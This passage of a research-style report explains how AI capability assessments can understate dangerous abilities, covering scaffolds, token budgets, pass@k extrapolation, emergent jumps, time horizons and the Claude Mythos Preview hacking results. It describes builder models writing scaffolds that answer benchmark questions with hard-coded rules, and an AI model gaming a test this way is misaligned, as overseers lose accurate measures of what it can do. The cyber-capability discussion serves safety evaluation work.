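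Cheap methods raised the score by more than 40% of its starting value, to over 81%. The most effective was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. This works only if an attacker can fail repeatedly without penalty, for example while studying a copy of a program offline. Against a live system that locks accounts after a few failures, the score on the first attempt matters, and the cheap methods improved that much less. The test set was also small, so each puzzle was worth almost three percentage points.

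The most cautious of these studies found the smallest gain. METR (2024) assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, research and question answering. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents, and believed that none were in the models' training data. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 30% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. The score rose to 38% when METR used the better prompts and tools it had developed over about a year and added a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

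| Source | Model and test | Earlier score | Later score | Attempts per task | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% | 1, then 10 | 2 months between publications |
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, corrected memory errors | 12% | 55% | 1, then 20 | Same study |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 1, then 5 | Weeks of development |
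| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, InterCode-CTF | 58% | Over 81% | 1, then several | 8 chip-hours |
| METR | GPT-4 (June 2023), mixed agent tasks | 30% | 38% | 1 throughout | About a year of scaffold development |

METR found much smaller gains than others did, partly because the number of attempts rose in every other row of the table, but the starting point probably matters more. METR's basic scaffold already let the model reason and run commands, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, while Meta's prompt allowed neither. A large gain therefore reflects the weakness of the earlier test at least as much as later inventions. A developer choosing the size of a buffer should look at gains over a competent first test, which on this evidence are much smaller than the best-known figures suggest.

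METR's 8-point gain should be only partly reassuring. METR tried a limited set of techniques, couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 freely, and expected that substantial further gains were possible. A stronger model can also gain more from the same scaffold, so one that adds little now might help a later model much more. On the corrected memory-error tests, with 20 attempts and the more sensitive crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored 32% without Naptime. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 39%. Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models had trouble combining so many tools reliably.

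Changing the scaffold can also easily make results worse. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse on METR's tasks than METR's basic scaffold did with the same model, so an assessor who uses a well-known scaffold can understate a model's abilities without realising it.

### Scaffolds built by stronger models

All of the scaffolds above took human effort to set up. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a strong model could do that work for a weaker one. They gave each "builder" model a workspace, 195 questions with answers, and access to the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and told it to write a scaffold to help that model. They then ran each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions about what characters in short stories know, believe and want.

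Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49%. With scaffolds, it averaged 76% over 57 runs, and every run beat the original score. The best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91%, compared with 62% for the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. The builders tested their work only about five times per run. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own scaffolds, it averaged between 66% and 71%, depending on the coding environment.

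However, it's doubtful how much of this came from GPT-5.4-mini itself improving. In the best run, ordinary program code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions, and the model answered the rest. One scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 used code or rules for practically every question and still scored 88%. The builders had found patterns in the questions and written programs based on them. This worked especially well on one of the four benchmarks, where the wording of a question often reveals the answer.

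This is direct tuning to a benchmark. The rules held up on questions the builders had not been shown, but those questions came from the same four collections. The collections date from 2023 to 2025, so the builders may have seen the questions in training. Extra rules can also interfere with a model that was already getting the answer right. When Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average rose from 76% to 87%, but scores fell in nine of the 20 pairings of builder and benchmark.

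If a model and its surrounding code can together do something dangerous, the risk is the same whichever of them provides the capability. The experiment did not test weapons or hacking tasks, which may be harder to reduce to rules. But if the method works for those tasks too, the release of a strong new model could increase what people can do with older, cheaper models that nobody planned to reassess.

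### Training the same model further

METR also measured how much further training improved GPT-4, using the same basic scaffold throughout. The model completed 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. METR got about as large an improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

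The gap may be somewhat inflated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it left out some groups of tasks on which a later GPT-4 agent had scored zero. The gap also includes gains from training OpenAI did before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so not all of it is growth in a released model. Still, a team that had tested only the raw model would have missed most of what customers could soon do with it. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap, because METR had kept the tasks apart.

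Further training can also improve a model with little data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 33 successful attempts it had made at their practice puzzles. The model then did better on the separate test puzzles, though none of the examples came from a human or a stronger model. When they repeated the training material ten times instead of five, the model's answers became less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts.

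Experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggest that more training of this sort won't necessarily make scaffolds unnecessary, so testing the model alone may not be enough for an assessor. "Student" models trained to reproduce what a model of the same size could do with its scaffold fell short. Larger students, longer chains of reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

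Their explanation comes from the theory of computation. A scaffold can carry out a long search step by step, while a model that reasons only briefly before answering is limited to much shallower calculations. The argument assumes that NL, a class of problems that includes finding whether a route exists through a network, is not contained in TC⁰, the class that certain fixed-depth circuits can solve. If that is right, fine-tuning and scaffolding are not substitutes, and a thorough assessment should try both together.

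### New weights under an old name

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version under the same name in June. Researchers can tell the two apart only because OpenAI gave each a dated label. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it thought the model probably came from a different pretrained model, in which case METR could not have attributed any improvement to later training.

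GPT-4o had at least three versions in 2024, from May, August and November, and Epoch AI had to specify that its comparison with o1 used the November one. Anthropic released two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so a score cited under that name without a date could refer to either. Some users began calling the later one "Claude 3.6" to avoid confusion.

A new name can also make a change look larger than it was. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If so, the model changed less when it got a new name than it had earlier under the old one. Only the developer knows for certain, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a higher score came from a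 better test, more training or a different model.

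## Can rising scores show what a test has missed?

Even without Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo did better on Meta's buffer-overflow problems with 20 attempts than with one. That rise suggested that its first score was too low, but didn't show how far a better scaffold would raise it. Assessors can look for such rises by testing a model with increasing amounts of effort and plotting the scores as an elicitation curve. Effort can mean tokens per task, attempts per task, examples used for fine-tuning, or weeks that engineers spend on the scaffold.

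Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per task, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 100 million. The curve is still rising when the test ends, so the model has headroom above 40%. Scores of 20%, 30% and 30% would show only that extra tokens had stopped helping in this scaffold, and the model might still do better with other techniques. The scores of METR's GPT-4 agents, for instance, had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, but METR hadn't tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations.

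### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured these curves on an unusually wide range of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. Each model had five runs per task in each condition, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

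The scaffold was deliberately simple. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, which the researchers call oracle feedback, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. (The cybersecurity tests used only the first condition.)

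Feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for an open scientific question. The condition without feedback was also generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer, and a real user wouldn't know which answer that was. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

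The table compares scores at the largest budget that other evaluators typically use with scores at the study's own limit. Its last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, so that readers can compare gains across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
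| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains varied between models by about 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

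TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the usual budget was already close to the study's limit, and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was almost as large as on FrontierMath. Small gains on the software benchmarks therefore don't mean that tokens are unimportant there. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

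### Growth at the cap

To judge whether a curve is still rising when the tokens run out, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y is the score in percentage points at a given budget. Take a model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% at a cap of 10 million. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, growth at the cap is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the rate held, the model would score about 53% with 100 million. The researchers call growth of less than 1 point weak, which corresponds to gaining less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

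All ten models that AISI tested on 71 capture-the-flag hacking puzzles were still above that line at the cap of 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

The threshold for continued growth is low for tests of this size. Each model had 355 runs at the hacking puzzles, so two successes in the second half of the token budget were enough to meet it. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, one late success was enough. Meeting the threshold is therefore weak evidence about any one model. It is harder to dismiss the fact that all ten models met it, and AISI's earlier study with the security firm Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks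 only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A flat curve can also come from the test's own rules. To avoid wasting tokens on repetition, the scaffold ended a run when another model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31% ended under this rule. Only 0.3% reached the limit of 30 million tokens, so a higher token limit could hardly have raised the score. The models had got stuck, and a scaffold that pushed them to try a new approach might have helped them solve more tasks.

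On HealthBench, the benefit of extra computation depended on how it was used. Scores stayed flat as runs used more tokens, but dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, using a pass-or-fail version of the scoring that counts the best attempt. An assessor who had tried only longer runs would have concluded that extra computation did not help on this test.

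### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

Older models often gained little from a large token budget because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. Newer models can work productively for longer. On the hacking puzzles, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a nearly perfect rank correlation (0.94) between release date and the size of the gain.

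Harder tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A tight token limit makes little difference to an old model that would fail the long tasks anyway, but it stops a new model that could have finished them. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

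Giving models a larger token budget raises their measured capability substantially. AISI summarises cyber skill as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same change raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over a year of releases, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An assessor who keeps the old 2.5-million-token limit so that scores stay comparable will therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

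The pattern has exceptions. Newer models did no better on HealthBench, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over the same wide range of budgets, which keeps the comparison fair without hiding what the new models can do.

Testing with larger token limits is affordable up to a point. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so giving a model five runs at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550. At the same price per token, raising the limit to 5 billion could increase the total to as much as $355,000. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets and looking for the lowest. That helps identify the most economical budget for hacking, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do. If a $2 run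 succeeds 20% of the time and a $10 run succeeds 40% of the time, the cost per success is $10 with the small budget and $25 with the large one, even though the model succeeds twice as often with the large budget.

### Extending a curve over tokens

Large tests are expensive, so assessors would like to predict their results from small ones. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points on its cyber tasks, which suggests extrapolating with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Extending that line gives 53% at 1 billion tokens and 100% at around 400 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten at some point, but the straight part doesn't show where.

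AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released up to February 2026 on scenarios including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and observed no plateau. Within months, McFadyen and colleagues found two plateaus on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently because it lacked the skill, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

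A model that scores near the top of a test may have far more ability than the test can measure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI therefore couldn't determine how their reliability would fall on longer tasks.

### Extending a curve over attempts

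Repeated attempts are easier to treat mathematically. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average of this over all its tasks.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Many of their curves roughly followed the formula

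share solved ≈ exp(a · k^b)

with a and b both negative. Fitting it to just those two scores gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and a prediction of about 70% for 2,500 attempts.

That prediction assumes that every problem can eventually be solved, because the formula approaches 100% as k grows. Several small models in the same study solved none of the problems in a programming contest dataset, even with 10,000 attempts each. The formula also fitted badly in some cases, most obviously on formal mathematical proofs. One curve on school maths problems stopped short of 100% because the answer key contained a mistake.

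Producing a correct answer among many attempts is also different from identifying it. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of harder maths problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 83% to 98%. When a vote or a scoring model chose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The first measure is the relevant one for an attacker who can test each result, for instance by running an exploit, while the second better fits someone following untested instructions for making a toxin.

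A curve can fit rising scores well and still leave their ceiling uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that ChatGPT Agent solved 27%, 34%, 40%, 45% and 49% of the problems with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts. Each doubling added about one point less than the one before, so Epoch AI expected roughly another 6 points in total, for a ceiling of about 55%. But the gains also fit a pattern in which each is about 83% of the last, which would add another 20 points and put the ceiling at 69%. Five data points are too few to show which pattern is right. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of the problems and scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so part of the ceiling came from the test itself.

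Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a line to the overall curve works poorly. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and a pattern that dominates at small k can give way to another at large k. Instead, they assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit this distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate pass@k from it. They also spend more of the attempts on the hardest tasks, which determine pass@k at large k. Their predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

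Any such method is limited by how little a small test can show about tasks the model rarely solves. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all 16 attempts in a small test 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.001%, it will fail all 16 almost every time, so the small test barely distinguishes the two tasks. After 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly have solved the easier task but has only a 1% chance of having solved the harder one.

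Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated the size of this problem for four combinations of model and benchmark. With 16 attempts per task, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that fit the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. Adding tasks doesn't remove this ambiguity, but adding attempts per task can. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to about 3% on the two mathematics sets where it had been widest. The beta method relies on an assumption to choose a value, so its prediction may be too high or too low. On one set of school maths problems, it underestimated failures by a factor of at least 85.

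All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so they don't cover an agent that learns from its failures, as Wei and colleagues' agent did.

### Forecasting rare answers

A developer may test a few thousand queries before release and then serve billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which behaviors would appear at the larger scale, such as whether any query would get a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the target answer, even if it had never done so, and looked at how that probability grew among the riskiest queries.

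In an invented example, the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, and would get the dangerous answer about once in every 60 tries. (Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries instead of two.)

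Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They were too high more often than too low, which is a reasonable bias for a safety tool.

These forecasts are narrower in scope than an assessment. For most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because this takes much less computation than sampling and grading full answers. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. More importantly, they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, but the method predicts only the effect of more queries of the same kind. *Estimating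 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a better way to estimate the individual probabilities, which could improve the inputs to such forecasts, but future queries could still differ from past ones.

### Reading the failures

An assessor can examine why the model failed and judge which failures somebody could easily fix, instead of extending a curve. Under METR's (2024) guidelines for this, assessors first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They improve the setup on development tasks and then run it on separate test tasks.

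Assessors then sort the remaining failures. Some are spurious, such as a refusal, a formatting error or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and assessors repair these or count them as successes. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, and still count as failures if work on the development tasks didn't fix them. METR also recognises trade-offs, where fixing a failure on one task would worsen performance on others. Assessors may treat these failures as spurious, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

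Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, fails 15 for spurious reasons and fails 45 for real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives an adjusted score of 55, which estimates what the model might achieve if assessors made a moderate extra effort. This estimate will be too high if fixing a formatting error exposes a deeper problem, and too low if the extra effort would also overcome some of the failures judged to be real.

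The second error is hard to avoid because the boundary moves. In 2024, METR's examples of real failures included difficulty compressing a long task's history to fit what the model can process at once. By 2026, AISI's scaffold routinely included automatic summaries, which newer models used to work through tens of millions of tokens.

METR asks assessors to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later gains. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result, and someone later compares the projection with what agents achieved. METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The later comparison is probably the most valuable part, because it would gradually replace those guesses with a record of how large the errors were.

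### Methods that don't exist yet

Every curve so far shows how scores change as the assessor uses more of a single technique. A curve drawn for GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, over tokens or attempts, could not have shown the effect of the reasoning training that probably turned it into o1 a few months later.

One way around this is to plot how much new techniques have added each year, with time on the horizontal axis. Eli and Joel set out to do this in the SaferAI forecast, using compute-equivalent gain as the measure. They wanted risk assessments of models whose weights leak or become public to account for later improvements. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine. They also called for measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to virology,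 for instance.

Better data would help predict steady progress of the kind seen before. A new technique that breaks with the trend would still come as a surprise, and its effect on a model that is already public can't be undone. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly argues that testers can imitate a particular group of attackers but probably not the entire machine learning research community. It proposes that developers both forecast improvements and monitor them by repeating elicitation on a fixed setup that cautiously approximates current conditions of use. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict a technique before it exists, but it detects the new capability only after other people can use it too.

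## Can a dangerous capability appear suddenly between assessments?

Forecasting and monitoring work best when capability grows at roughly the pace that past results suggest. For an assessor, a capability appears suddenly when it changes between one assessment and the next by more than the assessor expected from earlier results. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 24% and 28% on a set of hacking tasks. The assessor would expect about 32% from the next one, so 34% would be unremarkable and 50% would be a surprise. The 50% score would surprise the assessor even if the developer's engineers had watched the skill improve a little every day during training.

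A surprising score of 50% has several possible explanations, and the score alone can't show which is right. If a new method raised capability all at once and growth then returned to its old pace, the next model should score about 54%. If the trend steepened, so that each model now gains 22 points instead of 4, the next model should score about 72%. The skill may also have improved smoothly while the test gave credit only for complete success, which would have hidden most of the improvement until the end.

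### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing as models grow, then climb well above it past a certain size. If dangerous skills behave this way, a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about a slightly larger one.

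Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artefact of the choice of metric. According to the summary of their argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the sharp rises appear with metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit for an almost correct answer. With a smoother metric, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer, performance improves steadily and predictably with scale.

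Arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a task has 50 steps, it fails if any step fails, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p^50.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

An assessor who gave each model ten attempts would most likely see no successes from the model at 94% and three or four from the model at 98%, even though the underlying skill made no unusual jump between the two.

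*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some jumps remain even under continuous metrics. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, with some copies having an ability and others lacking it. The average over many copies rises gradually with scale. But a developer usually trains its largest model only once, so a gradual average doesn't rule out a sudden jump in that model.

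Du and colleagues looked for a better way to predict when an ability will appear. In 2024 they found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value. Developers can watch loss during training, so a known threshold would give useful warning. But finding the threshold normally takes a model that has already crossed it. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning and scaffolds add.

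Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried to predict the jump from models that had not yet made it. They grouped test questions by difficulty and found that overall scores could stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions. In an invented example, four models of increasing size score 40%, 50%, 40% and 60% on the easy half of a test, and 30%, 20%, 30% and 35% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 35%, 35%, 35% and 47.5%, so the total jumps suddenly even though the scores on each half changed at every step. Wu and Lo's method uses the changes within each group to predict the model size at which the overall score will rise sharply, and the scores of models beyond that size. The method is promising, but it needs a series of comparable models and enough questions at each level of difficulty,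 which a developer assessing one new model for weapons risks will rarely have.

### Why smooth progress can still surprise an assessor

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument largely answers the scientific question of whether skills themselves jump. It does little to solve the assessor's problem, because harm depends on completing the whole task. An attacker who completes 45 steps of a break-in and fails on the next has not broken in. All-or-nothing scoring may be a poor way to study how models learn, but it is close to what a capability threshold describes.

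Evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing a whole task from its success rate on individual steps, but small errors in the step rate become large errors in the estimate. If a model succeeds at 98 of 100 sampled steps, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. One standard error either way gives a range of 96.6% to 99.4% per step, or 18% to 74% for a 50-step task.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 49 steps and 2% of the time on the remaining one, so it completes the task about 1% of the time. If a successor succeeds on the hard step half the time and does no better on the others, it completes the task about 31% of the time. An assessor who tracked average success per step would barely notice the change, because the average would rise only from 97.1% to 98.0%.

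The calculation also assumes that an agent can't recover from mistakes. If a model that succeeds on 90% of steps can recognise each failure and try once more, with the same chance of success, it will complete 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of steps. Its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5% to 60% with no change in its weights. A better scaffold could therefore cause the entire jump in the table after the developer has finished testing.

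### Time horizons

A measure that combines tasks of many lengths should be less prone to this kind of jump. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons for software work, calculated much as AISI calculates them for hacking, although METR's headline figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is some of the strongest evidence that general capability grows continuously.

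The trend is much smoother than performance on any single task. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore suddenly become able to do one particular task, including a dangerous one, even if the trend is steady.

Even the slope of the trend is uncertain. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised test suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. When METR re-estimated 14 models with the new suite, progress looked faster, mainly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Time horizon estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate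 for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

These differences are large enough to affect whether a result counts as a surprise. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 196 days (the long-run pace) grows 1.9-fold. At the revised rate since 2023 it grows 2.6-fold, and at the revised rate since 2024 it grows 4.1-fold. An assessor who used the long-run trend would therefore see a fourfold increase over six months as a break, even though it fits the most recent trend.

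The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and that leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend can therefore steepen enough to surprise an assessor even when no single model stands out from it. An assessor who had planned for the November rate would have expected horizons to grow 1.7-fold in six months, while the later estimate implied 2.4-fold.

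### Breaks in the capability index

The clearest example of a true break is in Epoch AI's capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in June 2024, at 130.0. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improve by 6 points a year. At that pace, the best score would have risen by about 1.4 points in the next 12 weeks. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model, which scored 136.6. Even the low end of its confidence interval, 133.0, is twice the expected gain above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. No model without reasoning training matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

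The trend also steepened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, and tested how well each predicted scores not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. So it's safer to say that progress sped up during 2024 than to give a precise date or shape.

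METR's horizons also grew faster from 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* questions whether this independently confirms the result, because benchmarks partly reflect the models that people build them for. If developers concentrate on the kind of task that both measures contain, both will accelerate even if wider capability does not. Epoch AI's fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, also gives some reason for caution. It showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

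### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a dangerous capability rising sharply between one model and the next. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

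Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the resulting crashes by severity, from simple crashes to complete control of the program.

Other tests used larger sets of tasks or longer attacks. Anthropic used CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, to measure how often each model could reproduce known flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

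| Source | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known flaws reproduced in CyberGym | 67% | 83% |
| AISI | Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| AISI | Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Crashes in the two mildest grades | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Complete control of an open-source program | 0 | 10 |
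| Carlini and colleagues | Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |

Measures that give partial credit show a large improvement on something Opus 4.6 could already do, but measures that count only complete attacks show a capability that was almost absent before. The 50-step arithmetic predicts this pattern. In the same set of runs on The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose by 38%, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten.

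Some of these contrasts are smaller than they look. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws, so the count of 181 mostly measures how reliably the model could repeat a success. Across two versions of the test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use one. Ten attempts at The Last Ones is also a small sample. A model with a 20% chance of completing the attack would fail all ten times about 11% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been closer to success than its zero successes suggest.

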